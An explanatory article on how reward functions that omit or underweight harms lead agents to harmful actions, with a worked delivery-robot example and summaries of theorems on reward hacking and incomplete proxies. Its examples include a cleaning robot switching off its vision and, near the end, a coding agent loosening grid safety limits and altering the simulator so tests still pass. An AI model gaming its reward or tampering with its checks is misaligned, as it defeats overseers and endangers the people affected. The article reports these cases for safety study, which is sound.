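# Penalising every kind of harm in a multi-objective reward function

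## Rewards, harm dimensions and penalties

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high numerical score. The rule that produces the score is called the reward function, and designers often build safety into it by subtracting points for harm. Suppose a delivery robot is trained to earn points for parcels that arrive on time and lose points whenever it injures someone, but its designers didn't think to penalise property damage. If driving through a garden fence saves a minute and hurts no one, that route scores higher than going around the fence. Because the reward function favours such routes, better training would only make the robot find them more reliably.

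Harm dimensions are kinds of harm that people can score separately, such as injury, property damage and loss of privacy. A penalty is a term that lowers the reward in proportion to one measured harm. An omitted harm is one that people care about but that the specification neither penalises nor limits, such as property damage for this robot. Much of the research on multi-objective rewards concerns how to weigh listed harms against each other. Whether the same methods also help with a harm missing from the list is a separate and usually harder question.

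### From one score to a list of scores

The program that acts is the agent. At each step it is in some state, takes an action, and arrives in a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions in each situation, which may include an element of chance. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out the standard chain of definitions. The reward function $R$ assigns a number to each step, the return $G$ adds up those numbers over a whole run $\tau$ (one delivery, say), and the expected return $J$ of a policy $\pi$ is the average of $G$ over the runs that the policy might produce:

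$$G(\tau) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G(\tau)]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$. Many versions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Training algorithms search for a policy with a high expected return, and planning algorithms search for actions that lead to one.

A high return does not guarantee a good result. The true utility of an outcome is its value to the people concerned, counting every benefit and harm. The reward that designers write down or learn from data is a proxy reward, which stands in for true utility. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises the proxy reward while true utility falls.

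A multi-objective reward function returns a vector, or list of numbers, with one entry for each objective. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) gives the usual definition, $\mathbf{r}(s,a) \in \mathbb{R}^m$, where $m$ is the number of objectives. The delivery robot might have one entry for parcels delivered, one for injuries and one for property damage. When $m = 1$, this is the ordinary single-score problem. The entries stand for things that people want for their own sake. In a navigation task described in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), avoiding obstacles is a goal in itself, not just a hint that helps the agent reach its target, because a successful policy must also leave its surroundings intact. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes a similar shift in work on language models, from training on one score, which squeezes complex judgments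 into a single dimension, to training on a vector of separate reward signals.

One benefit of scoring each kind of harm separately is that people can diagnose an agent's decisions. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a household robot that has smashed a vase and whose owner asks why it did not swerve. If the robot has a single score, it can report only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. Separate scores would let it report that swerving would have nearly eliminated the risk to the vase but raised the risk of bumping into the family dog by 0.5 percent. The owner can then dispute the estimated risk to the dog, or accept the estimate and dispute how much importance the designers gave that risk.

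A list alone does not determine which policy to choose, however, since one may be better for the vase and another for the dog. Most methods therefore apply a scalarisation, a rule that turns the list into a single number. A reader commenting on an essay by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, asks whether this is just single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. That seems right for a fixed scalarisation. But the reader also notes that keeping the list still has two advantages, since people can inspect the separate entries and change the rule for combining them while the system is running.

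Both advantages apply only to objectives that the reward function includes. Smith and his co-authors argue that each objective can act as a safeguard against the others if designers identify all the fundamental ones. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, similarly require that the objectives of a system meant to serve many people include every aspect of the problem that any stakeholder considers relevant. They also report that most existing algorithms are efficient only for a small number of objectives and that most studies use two to four, whereas a system built on one well-known psychological theory of basic human values would need ten.

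### The general form of a penalised reward

The simplest reward with several penalties has this form:

$$R = B - \sum_{i \in P} w_i H_i$$

$B$ is the benefit, such as the value of punctual deliveries. $P$ is the set of penalised harm dimensions. $H_i$ is the amount of harm in dimension $i$, and the weight $w_i$ is the number of points deducted per unit of that harm.

We can extend the sum to every harm dimension that people care about by setting $w_i = 0$ for the ones outside $P$. The added terms are all zero, so $R$ is unchanged for every outcome. Leaving a harm out is therefore the same specification as giving it a weight of zero. A designer who doesn't mention property damage has given it a weight of zero, even if they would never do so explicitly.

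If property damage has zero weight, the robot ignores it when comparing two routes, however much the damage differs, and takes the faster route even if it saves very little time. The robot gains nothing from the damage itself, so it leaves a fence intact if the clear path is also the fastest. Heavier penalties on the listed harms do not make up for the missing term. They can even increase property damage, for instance when the robot swerves into a parked car to avoid a slight risk of brushing a pedestrian.

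How finely designers divide harms also matters, because a broad label can hide a harm that has no penalty. Knox and his co-authors note that a "collision" penalty in a self-driving car may combine harm to people and animals, damage to outside objects, and repairs to the car itself. They suggest splitting it into those parts, partly because adding a separate penalty for repair costs would otherwise count those costs twice. Splitting the penalty also helps designers notice omissions. If "collision" turns out to mean only contact with a pedestrian, for example, the reward function doesn't penalise hitting a fence.

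A weighted sum is one way to put harms into a specification. It multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. A constraint instead sets a ceiling on a harm and lets the agent maximise reward only among policies that stay under it. The constrained Markov decision process formalises this. A learned reward is a score predicted by a statistical model trained on people's judgments. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats it as an imperfect proxy because the number of judgments is finite.

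Leaving out a kind of harm has a slightly different effect in each case. In a weighted sum, a harm without a term adds nothing to the total. When harms are limited by ceilings, one without a ceiling has no limit. A learned reward may still penalise an omitted harm, but only if the person rating the delivery notices it. Someone who sees a broken fence may mark the delivery down even if "property" was never on a list of harms.

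### Missing, underweighted and mismeasured harms

When people say that a reward function "fails to penalise" a harm, they may mean that it omits the harm, gives it too small a penalty, or penalises a poor measurement of it. Suppose, for simplicity, that true utility has the same form as $R$, with correct weights $v_i$. The reward function then overrates an outcome by $v_i H_i$ if harm $i$ is missing, and by $(v_i - w_i) H_i$ if its weight is too small. If the system records $\hat{H}_i$ when the real harm is $H_i$, the error is $v_i H_i - w_i \hat{H}_i$, which can be large even when the weight is correct.

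Knox and his co-authors list eight attributes that matter to the value of a drive, including progress, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, passenger experience and effects on the world outside the car. Common safety statistics such as miles per collision cover two of the eight. A reward for progress with no term for passenger experience can produce a car that accelerates and jerks in ways passengers hate. The reward omits this harm, so the fix is to add a term for it.

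An underweighted harm is in the formula, so it is at least open to inspection, but the price is wrong. Knox and his co-authors tested published reward functions by comparing two imaginary trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination; in the other, it stays parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher score. The authors then asked how often a car could crash before each function would rate driving no better than staying parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would have approved of a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards hardly apply.)

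One argument for lenient penalties is that a learner that drives badly and is penalised heavily for every crash may find that the best policy is never to move. Knox and his co-authors accept that this can happen, but they would fix it in the training procedure, by starting with a better policy or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. That seems right, because how much a collision harms the person the car hits does not depend on how hard the task is to learn.

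Designers can care about the right harm but measure it badly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built a traffic simulation in which the real aim included short commutes but the proxy rewarded high average speed. The two usually go together, but not when a car waits indefinitely on the entry ramp. Average speed rises because the more numerous cars on the highway no longer slow down to let the car in, but average commute time also rises because that car is stuck. Raising the weight on speed would make this worse.

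Pan and his co-authors sort such errors somewhat differently. They call a wrong relative weight "misweighting", a wrong stand-in for the right concept "ontological", and a measurement that covers only part of the relevant area an error of "scope", as when a city monitors speed on its highways and pushes the congestion onto local streets. They have no separate class for missing harms, and they count a simulated pandemic policy that ignored political cost entirely among the ontological errors. It helps to treat missing harms separately here, because the specification contains no term for them that could be recalibrated. An auditor can challenge a weight or test a sensor by looking at the specification, but has to think of a missing harm before noticing that it isn't there.

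Designers have few tools for that search. Knox and his co-authors list eight "sanity checks" that a designer can run by hand, one of which looks for missing attributes. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the context of Autonomous Driving* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating reward functions in autonomous driving. It also judged that one of the eight checks, whether the reward accidentally encourages undesired behaviour, is impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

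### Side effects and incomplete contracts

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, brought the problem into the mainstream of AI safety research under the name "negative side effects". Their example is a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path. A designer who foresees the vase can penalise breaking it, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and identifying every such disruption may not be feasible. They wrote that an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" over the rest. They distinguished side effects from reward hacking, by which they meant gaming the objective itself, as when a cleaning robot switches off its vision so that it finds no mess. The term "reward hacking" is now used more broadly and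 covers many side effects as well. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments for safety problems, called the explicit listing of safety constraints labour-intensive and brittle, and cited a 1994 proposal by Weld and Etzioni as an example of the approach.

Economists studied a similar problem much earlier. Real contracts never specify what an employee or supplier receives for every action in every possible state of the world, as an ideal contract would. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, match each reason for this to a reason that rewards are misspecified. People cannot think of every contingency, and drafting terms for the ones they do think of takes time and money. Courts cannot verify some outcomes, much as designers cannot implement some rewards with known techniques. Sometimes the parties leave a gap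 on purpose, because they expect to know more later and to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, start from the same premise in a mathematical model, where the robot's objective can include only some of the attributes that the human values. The premise also applies to language models. As *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) points out, a complete contract for them would need a correct reward for every possible pair of input and output.

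Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom, who showed that strong incentives on a measurable task can pull effort away from an unmeasurable one. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a flat salary may work better. By analogy, a designer who cannot write a usable penalty for some important harm may do well to weaken the reward for speed, even though speed is easy to measure.

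A person hired to carry the boxes, under a contract that pays per box and never mentions vases, will still walk around the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this by implied terms. Courts, customs and reputation fill the gaps in a human contract, so a mover who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. Nothing comparable fills the gaps in a robot's reward function. A fixed penalty for breaking the vase would not fully replace these implied terms, because the right answer varies with the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, breaking the vase is acceptable, unless it is a sacred object and the patients believe that breaking it will hinder their recovery.

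## How one missing penalty makes a harmful action score highest

Suppose the delivery robot has four ways to do its job. It can take a careful route that harms no one. It can save time by pushing through a crowd, which injures people, or by driving through a garden fence. Or it can read customers' private messages to find out when they will be home and make fewer wasted trips. The table gives each option a benefit and an amount of each harm, in invented units. The correct weight for every harm is 1, so true utility is the benefit minus all three harms.

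| Action | Benefit | Injury | Property damage | Privacy loss | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful route | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Through the crowd | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Through the fence | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Using private data | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The careful route is the best. But suppose the designers reward only benefit at first, then add a correctly weighted penalty each time they see the robot cause a new kind of harm. The next table shows each action's score at each stage.

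| Penalties in the reward | Careful | Crowd | Fence | Private data | Highest score | Its true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 9 | 8 | Crowd | 2 |
| Injury | 6 | 2 | 9 | 8 | Fence | 1 |
| Injury, property | 6 | 2 | 1 | 8 | Private data | 0 |
| Injury, property, privacy | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Careful | 6 |

With no penalties, the robot drives through the crowd. When the designers penalise injury, it switches to the fence, and when they also penalise property damage, it starts reading messages. Each penalty is correct in itself, but the first two each make the result worse, and the robot takes the careful route only once the third is added. Adding the penalties in another order would not work any sooner, because in seven of the eight possible combinations at least one penalty is missing, and in all seven the highest-scoring action is harmful, with a true utility of 2 or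 less.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, describe a similar "whack-a-mole" pattern in AI training, where developers fix one kind of gaming and another appears in a dimension nobody was monitoring. They offer this as a general observation and don't measure how often it happens. A partial repair can also help. If the fence route did only 5 units of damage, its true utility would be 4, and penalising injury would improve the result from 2 to 4. A new penalty lowers one option's score, and the robot then takes whichever option scores highest, which may be better or worse than the one it replaced.

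### The condition for a harmful action to win

Take a harmful action $a$ and an acceptable action $b$. If we write out both scores as benefit minus weighted harms, and move the benefits to one side, we get:

$$R(a) > R(b) \iff B(a) - B(b) > \sum_{i \in P} w_i \, [H_i(a) - H_i(b)]$$

A harmful action beats an acceptable one exactly when its extra benefit exceeds its extra penalised harm. Using private data brings 2 more units of benefit than the careful route. If the designers have penalised only injury and property damage, its extra penalised harm is zero, so it wins. The privacy loss has zero weight, so its size makes no difference. (Rules other than a weighted sum lead to different conditions.)

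The same algebra gives the true utility lost by choosing $a$ over $b$. If the weights on the listed harms are correct, the score differs from true utility only by the omitted harm, so the loss is the extra omitted harm minus $a$'s lead in the score. For private data that is $8 - 2 = 6$, which is the drop from 6 to 0 in the table. The loss can never be larger than the extra omitted harm. Forgetting a harm is therefore a small mistake if the robot can do only tiny amounts of it, although a robot that optimises for longer may find ways to do much more.

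### A penalty that is too small

Now suppose the designers do penalise privacy loss, but with a weight $w$ that may be too low. Using private data scores $8 - 8w$ and the careful route scores 6, so the robot reads the messages whenever

$$8 - 8w > 6, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w < 0.25.$$

With a privacy weight of 0.2, the private-data shortcut scores 6.4 and the robot still chooses it, as it would with no privacy penalty. At 0.25 the shortcut ties with the careful route, and above that the careful route wins. The weight doesn't have to be accurate, since 0.3 leads to the same choice as the correct value of 1. The thresholds are higher for injury (0.5) and property damage (0.375) because those shortcuts bring more benefit for the same amount of harm.

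These thresholds depend on which actions are available. Suppose the robot discovers a more profitable way of using private data, with a benefit of 11 and the same privacy loss of 8. Its true utility is 3, still worse than the careful route, but any privacy weight below 0.625 is now too low, including the 0.3 the designers settled on. In general, if the correct weight is 1, then for any lower weight we can imagine an action that would exploit it, because the action only needs an extra benefit per unit of harm between that weight and 1. An approximate weight can be good enough if the designer knows every action the robot could take, but otherwise it needs to be much closer to the correct one.

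### When leaving out a harm makes no difference

Omitting a penalty does no damage if the robot gains nothing by causing the harm, as when the path that avoids the fence is also the fastest. This is probably less common than it sounds, because avoiding harm usually takes time, effort or money, and whatever the robot saves by not avoiding it counts as a benefit.

Omitting a penalty is also harmless if the unpenalised harm always occurs with a penalised one, and that penalty is large enough to outweigh the benefit. Suppose the robot could reach the messages only by breaking open a smart doorbell, causing 3 units of property damage. With property damage penalised, using private data would score 5, less than the careful route. If the damage were only 1 unit, it would score 7, more than the careful route. The protection also disappears if the robot can cause the unpenalised harm without the penalised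 one. If it learns to read the messages over the wireless network, it no longer needs to break the doorbell, and its score goes back up to 8.

### Hackable rewards and simplifications

So far we have asked only which action scores highest. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask for something stronger, which is that raising the proxy reward should never lower true utility at any point along the way. They treat the true reward and the proxy as two reward functions with expected returns $J_1$ and $J_2$. The pair is hackable, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

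$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may give equal scores to two policies that differ in true value, or different scores to two equally good policies. Two kinds of unhackable pair are easy to find but not very interesting. In the first, the rewards are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order. In the second, one of the rewards is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

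The comparison covers all pairs of policies, not just the best ones, because nobody can be sure where training will stop. It may end at a policy that is far from optimal or suddenly find a much better one. In one reported case, a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah learned to cartwheel and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

The delivery robot shows how demanding this is. With a privacy weight of 0.3, the careful route correctly scores highest. But using private data scores 5.6 and the crowd route scores 2, even though using private data has lower true utility. The pair is therefore hackable. A robot that switched from the crowd route to using private data during training would raise its score while lowering its true utility. For these four actions, the pair becomes unhackable only when the privacy weight reaches 0.875.

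At exactly 0.875, using private data ties with the fence route at a score of 1, and no pair of actions is in the wrong order. Skalse and his co-authors call this kind of proxy a simplification. A simplification turns a true difference into a tie for at least one pair of policies, but it never reverses a difference or breaks a true tie. If simplifications were easy to construct, designers could safely leave out details.

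Skalse and his co-authors test this idea on a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the true reward form an unhackable pair, because cleaning one room never scores higher than cleaning two. The proxy isn't a simplification, though, because it scores a clean attic above a clean kitchen, while the owner values them equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while their true values are 1 and 2.

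Ignoring differences in importance can also make a proxy hackable, depending on the true values. Suppose the true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, and the proxy gives 1 for each. This proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, however, the proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together, which are worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone. As a rough guide, Skalse and colleagues suggest that designers can leave out details if all the omitted details together matter less than any single detail they keep. But they found no simple rule that covers every case, even for this robot. The only sure method is to compare every pair of sets of rooms and check that the two rewards never rank them in opposite orders.

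### Why the result for all policies is so strong

The cleaning robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Many agents can also choose at random, and training often gradually adjusts the probability of each action. Policies that involve chance are called stochastic. Once we allow them, even the unhackable case above becomes hackable. With the proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, always cleaning only the attic scores 1 and has a true value of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen, and also cleaning the attic nine times out of ten, scores only 0.9 but has a true value of 1.9.

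In their main theorem, Skalse and his co-authors prove that two reward functions can be unhackable on the set of all stationary policies only if they are equivalent or one of them is trivial. (The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case.) A stationary policy chooses actions based only on the current state, possibly at random. The theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions in which every state is reachable. A proxy that leaves out something that matters therefore cannot be both useful and unhackable across all stationary policies.

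The reason is that expected return is linear in what the policy does. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. These numbers are called visit counts, and the expected return is just the reward for each state and action multiplied by its visit count, and added up:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a)$$

We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. For each reward function there is one direction in which the return rises fastest, and because the formula is linear, this direction is the same everywhere. Call the directions for the two rewards $u_1$ and $u_2$, each with length 1, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. A small step in the direction $u_1 - u_2$ changes the two returns in proportion to

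$$u_1 \cdot (u_1 - u_2) = 1 - \cos\theta \quad \text{and} \quad u_2 \cdot (u_1 - u_2) = -(1 - \cos\theta).$$

If the angle between the two rewards is zero, they rank every policy in the same order. Otherwise, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. Stochastic policies make this possible because they leave room for a small change in any direction.

In his own summary of the paper *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse points out that functions in general can ignore some distinctions that other functions make without contradicting them. For example, a function that is flat for negative numbers and rises for positive ones never ranks two numbers in the opposite order from a function that rises everywhere. Rewards can't ignore distinctions in this selective way once every stochastic policy is available.

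*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem without relying on the return being linear in the reward. It compares the slopes of the two returns as the policy's action probabilities change, and shows that either the slopes point the same way everywhere and the rankings are identical, or they point in different directions somewhere and a ranking is reversed. The argument also covers an agent that has the right reward but slightly wrong predictions about what its actions will do.

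By the theorem, omitting privacy makes the reward hackable unless privacy loss is the same for every policy or rises and falls exactly in step with the score. A small error in a weight is also enough to make the reward hackable. Suppose the delivery robot's privacy weight is 0.9. The four actions then score 6, 2, 1 and 0.8, which is the correct order. But a robot that takes the careful route one time in ten and otherwise reads messages scores 1.32 on average, more than the fence route's 1, even though its average true utility is only 0.6. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a reversal is large. When the two rewards nearly agree, the angle $\theta$ is small and so is $1 - \cos\theta$.

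### What changes with fewer policies

The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that a good training method would produce. Skalse and his co-authors tried two such restrictions. One keeps only policies that come close to the highest possible return, and the other keeps only policies that are nearly deterministic, meaning that in each state they almost always take the same action. The theorem holds for both sets because both still leave room for small steps in every direction. According to Skalse's summary, it also holds for policies that stay close to some trusted starting policy.

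The result changes when the set of policies is finite, such as when the agent never acts at random. Skalse and his co-authors prove that every true reward then has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. To find one, they gradually change the true reward into its exact opposite until two policies tie, just before any pair switches order. The tie means the reward is no longer equivalent to the true one, but it hasn't reversed the order of any two policies.

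*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the small correction that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. Two policies are enough to show why, since any proxy that distinguishes them ranks them either in the true order, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, or in the opposite order, which makes it hackable.

The theorem guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, but not that the designers' proxy is unhackable. The delivery robot's reward is hackable without the privacy penalty, even though the robot has only four actions. Designers also can't choose freely which distinctions to drop. In an environment with two states and four deterministic policies, Skalse and his co-authors found that any reward giving three of the policies the same value had to give the fourth that value too. Skalse writes in his summary that the finite result holds essentially because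 a proxy can differ from the true reward by a tiny amount without reversing the ranking of any two policies, so he doubts that it will help much in practice.

Removing particular actions can help more. If the robot has no access to customers' messages, the careful route scores highest even under a reward that penalises only injury and property damage. Designers who think of privacy can block that access. A robot limited to a short list of familiar routes can't read messages either, even if nobody thought of privacy when writing the list, but it also can't use new methods that would have been harmless and better. Skalse and his co-authors conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the possible policies or limiting optimisation, unless designers give up on maximising a reward.

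### How much a hackable reward should worry us

Skalse and his co-authors call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. The definition counts a reversal even if training would never lead to it. For instance, a robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would have a low proxy reward and a very high true reward, but no one needs to worry that it will do this by accident. The definition also counts reversals too small to matter. Skalse and his co-authors suggest ignoring reversals below some threshold, or measuring how likely training is to run into a reversal.

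Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose a less strict definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require the proxy to be correlated with the true reward when the agent follows that policy. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy leads to a worse true result than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this as

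$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde{r}}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $\pi^*_{\tilde{r}}$ is the best policy according to the proxy $\tilde{r}$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base policy.

Suppose the delivery robot's base policy is to pick each of the four actions equally often, which gives an average true utility of 2.25. Under that policy, a reward that leaves out privacy but penalises the other two harms correctly has a weak positive correlation with true utility, about 0.1. Optimising it leads the robot to read messages, with a true utility of 0, so this counts as hacking. With a privacy weight of 0.3, the correlation is about 0.4, and optimisation leads to the careful route and a true utility of 6. That isn't hacking on this definition, even though the pair is hackable in Skalse's sense. This definition seems closer to what a designer wants to know about a finished policy,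 but a designer can use Skalse's stricter one to spot a reward that works now but could fail if training stops early or the robot gains new options.

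## What stronger optimisation does to the harms left out

So far the delivery robot has chosen from four actions. Real agents search through far more possibilities than anyone could list, and a harmful option only matters if the search finds it. Suppose the robot draws up delivery plans at random. On average, one plan in 1,000 involves reading customers' messages, and the rest follow the careful route. The reward has no privacy penalty, so a plan that uses the messages scores 8 and a careful plan scores 6. If the robot draws up ten plans and carries out the highest-scoring one, it reads the messages about 1 percent of the time. This rises to 63 percent with 1,000 plans and 99 percent with 5,000. Average true utility falls from almost 6 to almost 0 under the same reward.

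Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that its chance of finding a rare flaw in the score depends on how common the flaw was to begin with and on the number of draws. Longer training and larger neural networks can also strengthen optimisation by helping an agent find higher-scoring behaviour. How much damage stronger optimisation does depends on how bad the omitted harm can get and on whether the agent gains anything by causing it.

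### A model with limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the state of the world $s$ by $L$ attributes. People's true utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. A harm is a fall in one of these attributes. For example, reading private messages lowers the attribute "privacy". The constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, represents limited resources. Each attribute $i$ has a floor $b_i$, the lowest value it can take.

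The robot's proxy includes only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, where $J < L$, and increases whenever one of them increases. The robot starts in some state and moves gradually through states that satisfy the constraint. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that its proxy score converges to the highest available score, or grows without limit if there isn't one. They assume nothing else about the path the robot takes.

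Their Theorem 1 is that if the robot's state settles to some $s^*$, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. To prove this, suppose an unmentioned attribute $k$ were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute $j$. The new state would be feasible, and it would score higher because the proxy doesn't depend on $k$. So $s^*$ can't have had the highest score, and the robot would not have settled there.

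The proof assumes that $C$ rises with every attribute, which means that all the things people value compete for the same resources. Lowering any of them frees resources for the robot to use elsewhere. The assumption therefore excludes the harmless omissions described earlier, where the robot gains nothing by causing the harm. The theorem is most relevant to harms that people spend time, money or attention to avoid.

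### A recommendation system that mentions two attributes out of four

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of these four attributes. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

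Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being, at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, and raises the first two attributes together. Suppose also that no attribute can go below zero.

| State | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, optimisation raises true utility, as the designers hoped. Revenue and engagement start out so low that raising them takes few resources, and true utility climbs to 20, the highest possible value. After that, each further gain removes more utility than it adds. In the last step, diversity and well-being each fall from 1 to 0, while the proxy score rises by only 0.14. A system that stopped 1 percent short of the maximum proxy score would leave people no worse off than at the start. The proxy score rises throughout, so it can't be used to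 detect when true utility begins to fall.

The total loss is also fairly small. True utility falls only from 16 to 14.14, because the unmentioned attributes can't go below zero.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 covers cases where the unmentioned attributes can fall much further. Its first condition is that changing the world too much in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact (here, closed and bounded). The second condition is that at least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. If both hold, fully optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings true utility down to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is. Conversely, if the first condition fails, a robot can fully optimise some incomplete proxy while true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

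The proof again uses a small trade. The set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact, so one of its states has the highest proxy score. From there the robot can lower an unmentioned attribute a little and raise a mentioned one, as long as the floor is low enough to allow it. This gives a higher proxy score than any state in the set. A robot that fully optimises the proxy must therefore end up outside the set, where true utility is below $u$.

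The recommendation system is not strictly an example of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as one. Squares get larger again below zero, so a well-being of −3 would use as many resources as one of 3. The system would therefore stop lowering well-being at zero even if the floor were much lower. To illustrate the theorem, we can change the rule so that each unit below zero frees one unit of the budget of 100. The next table gives the final true utility when the proxy is the sum of the attributes it mentions.

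| Attributes mentioned | Floor at 0 | Floor at −10 | Floor at −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | −18.6 | −280.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 | −4.5 | −175.5 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 8.2 | −75.5 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

When the floor is zero, a proxy that includes three attributes ends at 17.3, above the starting value of 16. When the floor is −100, omitting just one attribute leads to a final value of −75.5. Including more attributes helps in every column, but a nearly complete list comes close to a complete one only if the missing harm can't get very bad. Designers who can't list everything should therefore start with the harms that could become most severe, even if milder ones are more common.

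The first condition is often plausible, because most things become less valuable or more expensive as people get more of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine these two effects in a quantity they call sensitivity, which is the gain in utility per unit of resources spent on an attribute:

$$\text{sensitivity of attribute } i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

In the original recommendation example, the sensitivity of attribute $i$ is $1/(2 s_i)$. At the start, moving a small amount of resources from well-being to revenue does seven times as much good as harm. At $(7, 7, 1, 1)$, it does seven times as much harm as good. The first condition provably holds if utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, the cost per unit stays above some fixed positive value, and each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute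 grows.

The condition can fail if both utility and cost are linear. Suppose an hour spent on deliveries is always worth twice as much as an hour spent on anything else. A robot could then optimise deliveries forever, and true utility would keep rising even though everything else got worse. I don't expect many real values to work like this, since it implies that enough parcels could make up for any loss of life or privacy. The theorem also assumes that the proxy is fixed and the robot can alter every attribute, so it doesn't apply if people revise the proxy in time or the robot has to leave the unmentioned attributes alone.

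### How much information a safe objective needs

Theorem 2 covers what eventually happens if any attribute is missing, but not how much designers would have to specify to avoid a disaster. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to measure that amount in bits. They study consequentialist objectives, which reward an agent only for the outcome and not for how it got there.

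Marklund and colleagues' main example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, so fewer shutdowns occur, and changes the simulator so that the code still passes. The risk of a much larger blackout rises, but the reward has no term for that risk. Designers could patch this flaw once they knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to find and patch in advance.

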